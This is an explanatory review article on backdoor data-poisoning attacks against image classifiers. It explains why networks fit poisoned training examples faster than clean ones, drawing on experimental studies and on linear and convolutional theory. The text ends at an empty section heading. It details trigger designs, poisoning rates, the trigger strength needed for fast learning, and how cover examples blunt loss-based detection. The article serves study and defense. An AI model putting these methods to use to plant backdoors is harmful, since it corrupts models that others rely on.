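# Why neural networks learn poisoned training examples faster than clean ones, and when they do not

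## What is a poisoned example, and how is its learning speed measured?

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Attackers usually plant the backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data. In many experiments with image classifiers, the model fitted these altered examples within its first few passes over the data, well before it fitted the rest, and researchers have built defenses that rely on this difference in speed.

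Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated one of the first such attacks on neural networks in *BadNets*. They trained a traffic-sign detector on data in which some stop signs had a small yellow square on them and were labelled "speed limit". Then they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

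### One attack on CIFAR-10

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker picks 5,000 training images that do not show airplanes, overwrites a few corner pixels of each with a black-and-white patch, and changes their labels to "airplane". The patch is the trigger, and airplane is the target class. Each altered image is a poisoned example because it carries the trigger and is labeled as the target class. The other 45,000 images are clean examples. The label "airplane" now covers 10,000 images, half of which are patched images from other classes. A network trained on this data learns to tell the ten classes apart and also to classify images with the patch as airplanes.

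Mislabeled examples and cover examples are easy to confuse with poisoned ones. A mislabeled example, such as a cat that an annotator mistakenly marked as a dog, has a wrong label but no trigger. A cover example has the trigger but keeps its true label.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 5,000 out of 50,000, or 10%. Published rates do not all use the same denominator. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the training set and kept the originals, which for CIFAR-10 would give 5,000 out of 55,000, or about 9%. Other researchers count within the target class only. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) poisoned 0.5% of the target class, which was 0.05% of the training set.

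A finished model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on test images without the trigger. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, excluded images that already belonged to the target class from the attack success rate. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are airplanes, so if airplane were the target class and these images were included, a model with no backdoor would score close to 10% just by recognizing them.

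*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) tested nearly the same case, with a grid pattern as the trigger and a 10% poisoning rate. The attack success rate was 100%. Clean accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 89.1% for the same kind of network trained on unpoisoned data.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The CIFAR-10 case is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes labels, so anyone who looks through the airplane folder will notice the trucks. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

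When Turner and colleagues put the ordinary patch only on target-class images, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one choice of target class gave a success rate above 50%. A network can already classify a picture of an airplane from its wings and fuselage, so the patch adds almost nothing useful for training. They then made the pictures harder to classify, which left the patch as the easier cue.

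*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) repeats the usual view that clean-label attacks need higher poisoning rates and still succeed less often. The comparison is somewhat blurred because some rates are counted over the target class and others over the whole training set. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) found that their clean-label attack on handwritten digits weakened rapidly once they altered less than 20% of the target class, and they contrasted this with the 1 to 4% that sufficed for a dirty-label attack. But 20% of one digit out of ten is about 2% of the whole training set. Clean-label attacks are also limited to images in the target class, so poisoning 10% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set would use up every image in that class.

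### The triggers that recur

Experiments on learning speed draw on a fairly fixed cast of attacks, which go by short names.

- BadNets replaces a small patch of pixels, usually in a corner, with a fixed pattern.
- Trojan also uses a fixed pattern, a kind of watermark, which the attacker computes by working backwards from an already trained network to find a pattern to which it responds strongly.
- Blend lays a second image faintly over the whole picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random pixels. Each new pixel is α times the pattern plus (1 − α) times the original, so at α = 0.2 the picture is four-fifths photograph.
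- SIG, the attack of Barni and colleagues on traffic signs, adds faint sinusoidal stripes and leaves the labels alone. In a picture m pixels wide, the pixel in column j changes by Δ·sin(2πjf/m). They set Δ to 20, on a brightness scale that runs to 255, and f to 6, which gives six waves across the picture.
- Dynamic gives every image its own trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network to generate the patterns, and trained the classifier to ignore a pattern made for a different image.
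- WaNet adds no pattern. It bends the picture slightly along a smooth warping field. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warped 10% of the images this way and gave them the target label; another 20% received a randomly disturbed version of the warp and kept their true labels. These decoys work much like cover examples, since the network has to learn the one exact warp.
- CL is the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. They first add adversarial noise, a slight change to the pixels computed to raise another network's loss on the true label, and then apply the patch.
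- FC and LBA are feature-space attacks, which aim at the network's internal representation of an image more than at its pixels. FC stands for feature collision: as the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes it, the attacker modifies harmless images until their internal representations match those of target-class examples. LBA, the latent backdoor attack, hides the backdoor in the internal neurons of a network that someone else will later adapt to a new task.

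### Who controls what

Li and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they can change. Some can only poison the training data, some can also manipulate the training procedure, and some can edit the finished model's parameters. The question of learning speed arises mainly when the attacker controls only some of the training data. Someone else then trains the model in good faith on data from sources that may not be trustworthy.

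Such an attacker can be quite weak. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor the existing training data and could only add a few examples. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition set of around 600,000 gave the attack a success rate above 90%.

Several attacks on the list were not originally data-only attacks. In the original versions of Dynamic and WaNet, the attacker trains the model and hands it over finished. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, therefore classifies both as attacks that need control of training. It classifies Trojan the same way, though Li and colleagues include it among data-poisoning attacks. To test Dynamic as a data-only attack, Li and colleagues used the published pattern generator to make a poisoned dataset, then trained a model on it from scratch. Data-only results for Dynamic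 or WaNet are therefore results for adapted versions of those attacks.

The trainer has full control of the training process but does not know which examples are poisoned, how many there are, or whether there are any. A researcher who planted the poison can plot separate loss curves for poisoned and clean examples, but the trainer cannot, because the 50,000 loss values are not labeled as poisoned or clean.

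### Loss, epoch by epoch

Training is divided into epochs. In each epoch, the training procedure goes through all the examples once and adjusts the network's weights as it goes to lower a penalty called the loss. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If the network gives probability p to the label attached to an example, the loss on that example is −ln p. The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.1, 0.51 when p is 0.6, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes therefore starts with a loss of about 2.3 on every image.

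The loss is computed against the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. For an image of a truck with a patch and the label "airplane", a loss of 0.01 means that the network assigns "airplane" a probability of about 99%. Low loss on a poisoned example is a sign that the network has learned the backdoor.

An example's loss also depends on which network computes it. Turner and colleagues trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 dirty-label poisoned examples. The poisoned examples tended to have high loss, as expected, since this classifier had never seen the trigger and the labels were wrong. About 20 of the 100 were among the roughly 300 images with the highest loss. An auxiliary model used to sort data in this way is called a reference model. The same patched truck can have a high loss under a clean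 reference model and a very low loss under the network that is training on it. Claims that poisoned examples are learned fast are about the network being trained.

### Three ways to measure speed

The sequence of losses that an example, or a group on average, goes through over the epochs is its loss trajectory. The learning-speed gap is the difference between how early the loss falls on poisoned examples and how early it falls on clean ones. Researchers have measured it in three ways, and an invented snapshot shows how the three can come apart. Take 100 training images, 10 of them poisoned, at the end of some early epoch:

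| Loss (probability of the given label) | Poisoned images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (0.99) | 9 | 30 |
| 0.51 (0.6) | 0 | 30 |
| 2.3 (0.1) | 1 | 30 |
| Mean loss | 0.24 | 0.94 |

The most common measure, used for most published curves, is the mean loss of each group. Here the clean mean is about four times the poisoned mean, which would appear as a clear gap on a plot. But only someone who knows which examples are poisoned can draw that plot. The trainer's overall mean is 0.87, which does not show that any examples are poisoned.

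Group means also depend on whether the trigger reaches the network intact. Many training pipelines randomly crop and flip images, which can damage a trigger, and Li and colleagues turned this off when they trained their backdoored models. Wu and colleagues found that in some BadNets runs, the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, although the backdoor worked well at test time. They suspected that the random transformations had cut out the small trigger patch.

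Training accuracy by group is the share of examples in each group for which the network's top answer matches the given label. If we count the images at probability 0.1 as wrong and the others as right, accuracy is 90% for the poisoned group and 67% for the clean group. Accuracy is easy to interpret, and a few examples with very large losses can't distort it as they can the mean loss. But it counts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.99 equally as correct, so it doesn't show the network becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. Wu and colleagues also tracked accuracy on each example and counted "forgetting events", in which the network gets an example right in one epoch and wrong in the next.

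A defense has to work with the distribution of per-example losses at one epoch. In the snapshot, 39 images share the lowest loss, and only 9 of them are poisoned. A trainer who removed all 39 would lose 30 clean images and still leave one poisoned image behind, despite the fourfold difference in mean loss. The clean group is nine times as large as the poisoned group, so even a modest fraction of easy clean images can outnumber the poisoned ones.

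Li and colleagues trained on data with BadNets poison at a 10% rate, stopped after 20 epochs of ordinary training, and looked at the 1% of images with the lowest loss. The poisoned share of these images was 26% on CIFAR-10, 89% on GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs), and 21% on a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. Many clean images had also reached a low loss by that epoch, so their defense changes the training loss to keep the losses of clean and poisoned images apart before it isolates suspected examples.

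## How much faster are poisoned examples learned?

Most later work starts from the loss curves that Li and colleagues published in 2021. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with one attack at a time, trained a fresh network on each of the nine poisoned datasets, and plotted the mean loss on poisoned and clean images separately. The clean loss fell steadily. For six of the nine attacks, the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs. For the other three, SIG, FC and LBA, the poisoned loss still fell faster than the clean loss in the first few epochs.

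The network was WideResNet-16-1, a small 16-layer convolutional network (the usual kind of image classifier in this research). Eight of the nine attacks are on the list above. The ninth, DFST, uses a generator network to change the visual style of the whole picture, and the new style is the trigger.

Two epochs is early in training, but it amounts to about 780 weight updates with batches of 128 images, a common size. By then the network has trained on each of the 5,000 poisoned images twice.

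Li and colleagues observed that many clean images also have a low loss after epoch 20, which would suggest that the network learned the poison very roughly ten times faster, though they did not calculate a ratio themselves. But they also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 20. Such a cut often lowers the training loss sharply, so the timing of the cut may partly explain why clean images took that long to reach a low loss.

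These runs did not use random cropping or flipping, and it is hard to say whether that widened or narrowed the gap. The trigger stayed intact in every epoch, which should help the network learn it. But a network also fits clean training images sooner when it sees the same pixels each time.

Li and colleagues presented curves for two more datasets as further evidence of the same pattern. They used the same small network for GTSRB and the deeper ResNet-34 for a 12-class subset of ImageNet. The ImageNet subset has only 12,406 images, but they are 224 pixels a side, compared with 32 for GTSRB. However, they ran only BadNets, Trojan and Blend on these datasets. All three were among the fast attacks on CIFAR-10, so the curves don't show how quickly the slower attacks are learned on other datasets.

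Ying and Wu (2023), in *DLP*, measured training accuracy instead of loss. They used the same network, dataset and poisoning rate, with BadNets as the dirty-label attack and SIG as the clean-label one. Under both attacks, accuracy early in training was higher on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. This helps rule out the possibility that a few very hard clean images explain the loss curves by keeping the average clean loss high. The result doesn't extend the finding to a new setting.

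Both papers give the poisoning rate for SIG, a clean-label attack, as 10%. If that is a share of the whole training set, every target-class image had SIG's stripes, and the clean group contained only the other nine classes. The network could then have used either the stripes or the object itself to predict the label, and it might have learned the poisoned images faster partly because the target class was easy.

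### More poison, faster learning

Li and colleagues also tested BadNets at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates. Part of the difference may come from how often the network is trained on the patch, which is 5,000 times per epoch at a 10% rate and only 500 times at 1%. If only the number of exposures mattered, a network at 1% would need 20 epochs to learn what a network at 10% learns in two. By then it would also have fitted many of the clean images.

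Wu and colleagues later plotted a wider set of loss curves on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network. They varied the attack, the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger, which can be the size of the patch in BadNets and is how strongly the second image shows through in Blend. In most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and it fell faster still with a higher poisoning rate or a stronger trigger.

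The exceptions were the BadNets runs mentioned earlier, in which the poisoned loss was no lower than the clean loss. If random cropping was the cause, it removed the patch from some poisoned images, leaving them simply mislabeled. Their high loss would raise the mean poisoned loss even if the network had quickly learned the images that kept their patches.

Wu and colleagues also found that the network rarely forgot poisoned images once it had learned them, and that these images produced much larger gradients than clean ones. An example's gradient describes how the loss on that example changes as each weight changes, and training uses it to adjust the weights. The poisoned images also kept a high gradient signal-to-noise ratio for longer, meaning their gradients pointed in similar directions from one example to the next.

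Across runs, more poison or a stronger trigger made the gradients on poisoned images smaller, even though the network learned those images faster. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the images are easier to learn. That makes sense, since an example contributes almost no gradient once the network assigns its label a probability near 1, so a small gradient late in training can be a sign of fast learning earlier.

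The poisoning rate can also determine whether a defender can use the gap. Wu and colleagues ran the defense of Li and colleagues against the clean-label attack CL and examined the 500 images it isolated for their low loss. None of the 500 was poisoned at a 5% poisoning rate, and all of them were at 10%. I would not read this as a smooth effect of the poisoning rate, because poisoning 5% of the whole training set means poisoning half of the target class, and poisoning 10% means poisoning all of it.

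A poisoning rate also depends on both the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data. Most experiments fix the size of the training set, so adding poisoned examples means removing clean ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instead kept the poisoned examples fixed and added clean ones. In several settings, including an image classifier, a model fine-tuned on a small poisoned set alone could fail to learn the backdoor, but the same poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that the model can't tell from the poisoned examples alone which feature the behavior depends on, and the clean examples let it identify the trigger. This result concerns the finished model rather than learning speed, but it means that a higher poisoning rate does not always produce a stronger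 backdoor.

### Turning up the weight of the poison

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measured speed without counting epochs. They treated the backdoor as something that a classifier learns incrementally, as the poisoned data gradually gain influence over training. The classifier minimizes

L(clean data) + β · L(poisoned data) + λ · Ω(weights)

Here L is the loss, and β sets how much the poisoned data count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the clean data). The last term, regularization, penalizes large weights. A larger λ forces the classifier to stay simpler.

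For each value of β, there is a trained classifier, and its loss on triggered test images gives one point on the backdoor learning curve. If the curve drops steeply near β = 0, the classifier picks up the backdoor even when the poison has very little weight. Cinà and colleagues summarize this with the slope of the curve at β = 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1:

θ = −(2/π) · arctan(∂L/∂β)

A value near 1 means that the classifier learns the backdoor quickly, and a value near 0 means that it hardly learns it. For simple classifiers, the slope is calculated with influence functions, which estimate how the trained weights would shift if some training examples counted slightly more.

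Most of their experiments used linear and kernel classifiers, which are much simpler than deep networks, on two-class problems with 1,500 training images, such as telling handwritten 7s from 1s or airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1%, 10% or 20% of the data and doubled the width of the patch, from 3 to 6 pixels on the digits and from 8 to 16 on CIFAR-10. More poison, larger triggers and weaker regularization all made the curves steeper, so learning speed depends on the model as well as the attack. Some strongly regularized classifiers stayed accurate on clean images and barely learned the backdoor, though larger or more visible triggers left fewer settings where this worked.

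The results for deep networks are harder to interpret. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The exact slope is unstable for these networks, so they approximated it from the change in loss between β = 0 and β = h. With h = 0.01, all slopes were between 0.9955 and 0.9992, close to the maximum of 1. For ResNet-18 after 10 epochs, the slope was 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poisoning, although the attack success rate rose from 42% to 88%.

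The difference is clearer at h = 1, where the values are 0.903 and 0.919. But at h = 1 the number reflects the total fall in loss between ignoring the poison and giving it full weight, so it no longer measures how quickly the fall begins. The attack also differed from those of Li and colleagues, because it mapped each class to the next one instead of mapping every triggered image to a single target class.

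### Do networks learn stronger attacks faster?

Li and colleagues concluded that the stronger an attack is, the faster the loss on its poisoned examples falls. The best evidence for this comes from comparisons that vary only the dose of the same attack. Li and colleagues' BadNets curves, most of Wu and colleagues' curves, and Cinà and colleagues' results with simple classifiers all support it.

Comparisons between different attacks are much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues judged strength by the finished model's attack success rate, and the three slow attacks did have the lowest rates, which fits the claim. But two of the three were barely lower than the rest. The rates were 88.5% for FC, 99.1% for LBA and 99.5% for SIG, and the next lowest was 99.8% for DFST. SIG and DFST differ by only about 30 images in 10,000. Only FC was clearly weaker, and it also differed from the others in using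 a single source class.

The attack success rate is also a poor measure of strength when most attacks score close to 100%. The same experiments at a 1% poisoning rate spread the attacks out much more:

| Attack | Success rate at 10% poisoning | Success rate at 1% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.5% |
| Trojan | 100% | 97.1% |
| Blend | 100% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 99.9% |
| SIG | 99.5% | 62.1% |
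| CL | 99.8% | 54.4% |

BadNets' success rate fell by only half a percentage point when the poisoning rate dropped from 10% to 1%, yet its loss curves at those rates were clearly different. CL was one of the fast attacks at 10% but had the lowest success rate of the six at 1%. Any ranking of attacks by strength therefore depends on the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues published loss curves at 1% only for BadNets.

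The ranking of attacks by speed can also depend on what is measured. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defense that adds a branch to the network that is especially sensitive to shortcuts such as triggers. Its experiments followed eight attacks from initialization to epoch 6 and compared gradient sizes in the extra branch and the original one. The ratio was about 1 at the start and stayed there for clean images. For poisoned images, it rose above 20 under BadNets and above 1,000 under SIG. SIG was one of the slow attacks in Li and colleagues' loss curves, but by this measure it stands out far more than BadNets. The two results do not contradict each other, because the ratio depends on the design of the extra branch.

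*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned the poisoned examples from some attacks more slowly than clean ones.

### Individual examples and larger models

Mean curves do not show how many poisoned images the network learns early. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) ranked training images by their loss, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with 10% Blend poison. They used reverse cross-entropy, which equals a constant times (1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the image's label. This ranks images in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, since both fall as p rises.

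Most of the images with low loss were poisoned, though some clean images had similar losses. Loss seems to have separated poisoned from clean images better here than in Li and colleagues' experiment with BadNets, where only 26% of the lowest-loss images were poisoned after 20 epochs. But the two experiments used different attacks and different networks, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

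Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* that loss curves give limited insight into what a network is learning. They estimated the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, between the input images and the network's last hidden layer. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poison learned the poisoned images rapidly early in training. Its last hidden layer also carried more information about poisoned images than about clean ones, and this difference persisted later in training. Liu and colleagues think the network encodes both the trigger and the original picture. The pattern over time varied across the six attacks they studied.

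These studies cover a narrow range of models and data:

| Study | Models and data | What it tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB; ResNet-34 on 12 ImageNet classes | Mean loss by epoch |
| Wu and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Mean loss, forgetting and gradients |
| Ying and Wu | WideResNet-16-1 on CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy |
| Cinà and colleagues | Simple classifiers on pairs of classes; ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Imagenette | Test loss as the poison gains weight |
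| Zhao and Wressnegger | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Loss of individual images |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Mutual information |

All the deep networks in the table are convolutional, and each of these studies used CIFAR-10 in at least some experiments. Most of the loss curves come from attacks with a single target class, and *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a rapid drop in poisoned loss only for such attacks.

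There seem to be no comparable published curves for the full ImageNet or for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defenses that work well on convolutional networks perform significantly worse on vision transformers. Many of those defenses do not use learning speed, so their worse performance is weak evidence of how fast a transformer learns poisoned examples, although a smaller learning-speed gap could be one reason for it.

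## Why are poisoned examples learned early when other wrongly labeled examples are learned late?

In a dirty-label attack, every poisoned example has a wrong label. Research on random label errors shows that a network usually fits correctly labeled examples first and mislabeled ones much later, which suggests that it should fit poisoned examples last.

### Networks fit random mistakes last

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after replacing 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks reached high accuracy on the training set, then declined. They concluded that networks first learn patterns that also hold for new images and only then fit the random labels.

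They also estimated how complicated the learned function was at each point in training by counting the held-out images that a tiny change to the pixels (at most 0.3 on a scale of 255) could push into another class. The count rose steeply once the network began to fit the random labels, which suggests that it was bending its class boundaries around individual images.

In another experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks for one epoch from different random starting points. On real data, the networks consistently got some images right and others wrong. When random noise replaced the images, how often the networks got each example right varied no more than chance would produce. The easy images were presumably ones that shared a pattern with many others. Adding more data also slowed training much more on noise than on real images. Each new noise image has to be memorized separately,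 whereas a new photograph of a truck mostly repeats what the network has seen in other trucks.

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and plotted the correctly and wrongly labeled images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images. It memorized the wrong labels later.

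The loss on a mislabeled example can therefore rise before it falls. If a cat is labeled "dog" and the network gives "dog" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, twice the starting loss of 2.3 for an untrained ten-class network. Many methods for cleaning up noisy labels, and a backdoor defense called iterative trimmed loss minimization, rely on this by treating high-loss examples as probable mistakes.

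The label "airplane" on a patched image of a truck is as wrong as the label "dog" on the cat, yet in most of the experiments described so far, the loss on such patched images was among the first to fall.

### What the poisoned examples have in common

Li and colleagues attributed the early fall to the attack's design. The attacker adds an explicit correlation between the trigger and the target class, while the clean data contain some hard images that take many epochs to learn. They also argued that backdoor attacks fundamentally require fast learning, since a trigger that is hard to learn would fail or need many more poisoned examples. This second claim is weaker, because an attack succeeds whether the network learns the trigger in epoch 2 or epoch 60, as long as it has learned it by the end of training.

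The correlation affects learning speed because each weight update averages the gradients from individual examples. In the CIFAR-10 case, all 5,000 patched images push the weights toward a stronger link between the patch and "airplane", so their contributions add up. Random labeling mistakes don't add up this way. One cat labeled "dog" and another labeled "truck" push the weights in different directions, and thousands of correctly labeled cats outweigh both. To fit a mislabeled cat, the network has to use some detail peculiar to that picture, and only one example in 50,000 contributes to learning it.

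A wrong label does not by itself make an example slow to learn. If an annotator mistakenly labeled every photograph with a certain watermark "airplane", the network could learn that mistake early too, and would then have an unintended backdoor.

The large gradients that Wu and colleagues measured on poisoned images in *BackdoorBench* fit this account. The paper compared the average gradient of the poisoned images with that of the clean ones. Averaging shrinks gradients that point in different directions and preserves those that agree. The difference was especially large in early epochs, and Wu and colleagues attributed it to the poisoned examples all being pulled toward the same destination.

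However, the poisoned images share a label as well as a trigger, while the clean images have ten different labels. Some of the agreement would appear even without a trigger, because 5,000 examples labeled "airplane" all push the airplane score up. A better control would be a group of images without the patch, all mislabeled "airplane". If the average gradient for that group were much smaller, the trigger would be the more likely cause of the agreement.

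The order of learning has a firmer theoretical basis when the wrong labels are random. Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved this order for a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on two clouds of points centered at +v and −v. With probability Δ, a coin flip replaces an example's label, so at most half the labels are wrong on average. The proof assumes that each dimension has little noise and that the number of dimensions is slightly below the number of examples, with both numbers growing without limit.

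At first, every example has a similar influence on the gradient, so the correctly labeled majority determines its direction. The classifier then gets better at predicting the true classes, even for the wrongly labeled examples. As it fits the correctly labeled examples, their influence shrinks and that of the wrongly labeled ones grows, until the classifier eventually memorizes all the wrong labels. The theorem predicts this order, but the model it analyzes has no trigger.

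### A linear example with a trigger

The following calculation is an illustration made for this reference. It covers the first training step of a simple linear classifier with an added trigger.

There are N examples. Each has a true class z and a label y, both +1 or −1, and an input with three kinds of features:

- a class feature, equal to s·z
- a trigger feature, equal to a if the example is poisoned and 0 otherwise
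- a private feature of size b, which no other example has

A fraction r of the examples is poisoned. All of these come from class −1 and have the label +1.

The classifier is logistic regression without an intercept. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The margin is y times the score, and a larger margin means a lower loss. All weights start at zero, so every margin starts at zero and every example initially has the same influence.

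After one small step of gradient descent, the weights are proportional to the average of y times the input. For the class feature, this average is s(1 − 2r), because a fraction 1 − r of the examples pushes the weight up and a fraction r pushes it down. The average is r·a for the trigger feature and has magnitude b/N for each private feature. Up to a common factor, an example's margin is its label times the dot product of these weights and its features. For comparison, the last row of the table replaces the poisoned examples with the same share of mislabeled examples that have no trigger. The last two columns use s = 1 and a = 5 and leave out b²/N.

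| Example | Margin after one step | r = 0.1 | r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | s²(1 − 2r) + b²/N | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Poisoned | r·a² − s²(1 − 2r) + b²/N | 1.70 | −0.73 |
| Mislabeled | −s²(1 − 2r) + b²/N | −0.80 | −0.98 |

The class feature contradicts the labels of both poisoned and mislabeled examples, so it adds the same penalty, −s²(1 − 2r), to their margins. For poisoned examples, the term r·a² can outweigh this penalty because all of them contribute to that term. For a mislabeled example, only its private feature can offset the penalty, and that feature's contribution is divided by N. With 50,000 examples and r = 0.1, b would have to be 200 times as large as s to bring a mislabeled example's margin up to zero.

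Ignoring b²/N, the poisoned examples lead the clean ones only if r·a² is greater than 2s²(1 − 2r). At r = 0.1, a² must exceed 16s², so the trigger feature has to be more than 4 times as strong as the class feature. At r = 0.01, a² must exceed 196s², so it has to be more than 14 times as strong. If a² is half the threshold for a given r, the poisoned margin is zero after the first step. If a² is between half the threshold and the full threshold, the loss on poisoned examples falls, but more slowly than the loss on clean ones.

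A shared trigger therefore doesn't guarantee that the poisoned examples are learned first. In the r = 0.01 column, their loss initially rises. They can still overtake the mislabeled examples, because the clean examples have less influence once the classifier starts to fit them, and the shared push from the poisoned examples then makes up more of each update. An attacker can also weaken that push by adding cover examples, which contain the trigger but keep the label −1 and so reduce the average for the trigger feature.

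### What a deep network adds

In the linear example, the class feature and the trigger are given as inputs, but a deep network has to learn to detect both. A patch with the same pixels in the same corner needs only a simple detector, while telling an airplane from a bird probably takes several layers. This may give the trigger a large advantage that is absent from the linear example, consistent with networks' general bias toward simple features.

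The quantities a and s are also hard to interpret in a real network. If the threshold of 4s refers to raw pixels, it looks difficult to meet, because a patch three pixels wide is tiny compared with the rest of the picture. But whether the patch meets the threshold should depend on how strongly the network's internal features respond, which changes as the network learns.

Real classes are also more varied. A truck may be recognizable by its wheels in one picture and by its cab in another. Suppose each example shows only one of K equally common class features. Only 1/K of the data then supports each feature, so the margin of a clean example shrinks to s²(1 − 2r)/K and the threshold for a² falls by a factor of K. With K = 16, a trigger in 10% of the data needs to be only slightly stronger than a class feature to be learned first. Real training also takes thousands of steps on small random batches,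 and the first step can't determine what happens over the whole run.

### A race in a convolutional network

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) presents a theory that predicts learning speed and accounts for the variety of features. In its model, each input consists of separate patches. One patch contains one of K equally common class features, another contains strong noise, and the rest contain weak background noise. The attacker replaces a background patch with the trigger and changes the label. The network has two layers, and gradient descent trains only the first.

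Their argument for the timing follows how strongly a filter, a set of first-layer weights, responds to the trigger. Call this response g, the trigger's norm (its size as a vector) ‖v‖ and the share of poisoned examples r. Near zero, their activation function is proportional to the cube of the response, so its slope is g². Leaving out constants, the response grows as

dg/dt = r · ‖v‖² · g²

This growth is slow at first and then speeds up sharply. The response starts at about σ₀‖v‖, where σ₀ is the scale of the random initial weights, and solving the equation gives the time needed to reach a fixed size:

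T(trigger) ≈ 1 / (r · σ₀ · ‖v‖³)

The same reasoning for a class feature of norm ‖u‖, which appears in a fraction 1/K of the data, gives

T(class features) ≈ K / (σ₀ · ‖u‖³)

when the poisoned share is small. The network thus learns the trigger first if (‖v‖/‖u‖)³ is much larger than 1/(rK). Li and Liu compare this to a race in which each class feature has n/K examples behind it, out of n in total, and the trigger has all the poisoned ones. With 5,000 poisoned images out of 50,000, the trigger has more examples than any single class feature as soon as K exceeds 10. At 1% poisoning and K = 10, the trigger's norm would have to be well above 2.2 times that of a class feature.

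The cube comes from the activation function, so it may not apply to other networks. But in the theory, as in the linear example, learning speed depends on how many examples share a feature and how strong that feature is. The theory therefore also predicts that a trigger that is too rare or too weak takes longer to learn than the class features.

The formal theorem states that the attack success rate is high after some point in training, and that clean accuracy is also high after a later point. It assumes class features of norm 1 and requires r·‖v‖² to be much larger than 1/K, a somewhat stricter condition than the one with the cube. It also assumes that the trigger and all class features are at right angles to one another and that the poisoned share tends to zero as the dataset grows.

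The theorem assumes that the number of training examples is much smaller than the square root of the number of dimensions in each patch. Taken literally, this condition would require patches with well over 2.5 billion dimensions for 50,000 examples, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. The theorem therefore offers a possible mechanism, but it can't be used to calculate when a real network will learn a trigger.

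Li and Liu tested some of the predictions on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 with 5% BadNets poison, the loss fell faster on poisoned data than on clean data during the first five epochs, and the average gradient on poisoned data was larger. On MNIST with 10,000 training images, they measured how long the attack success rate took to rise above 95% and stay there. This time fell from 18 to 9 (apparently epochs) as the poisoning rate rose from 2% to 10%.

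More poison shortened the time, as predicted, but not in inverse proportion to the poisoning rate, since five times as much poison would then have cut it to a fifth. The two times measure slightly different things, though, because a stable 95% success rate probably comes later than the first strong response to the trigger. Dataset size also mattered. At 5% poisoning, the network needed 26 epochs with 4,000 images and 11 with 10,000, but the total amount of training was nearly the same, at about 104,000 and 110,000 image presentations.

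### Gradient alignment and fixed features

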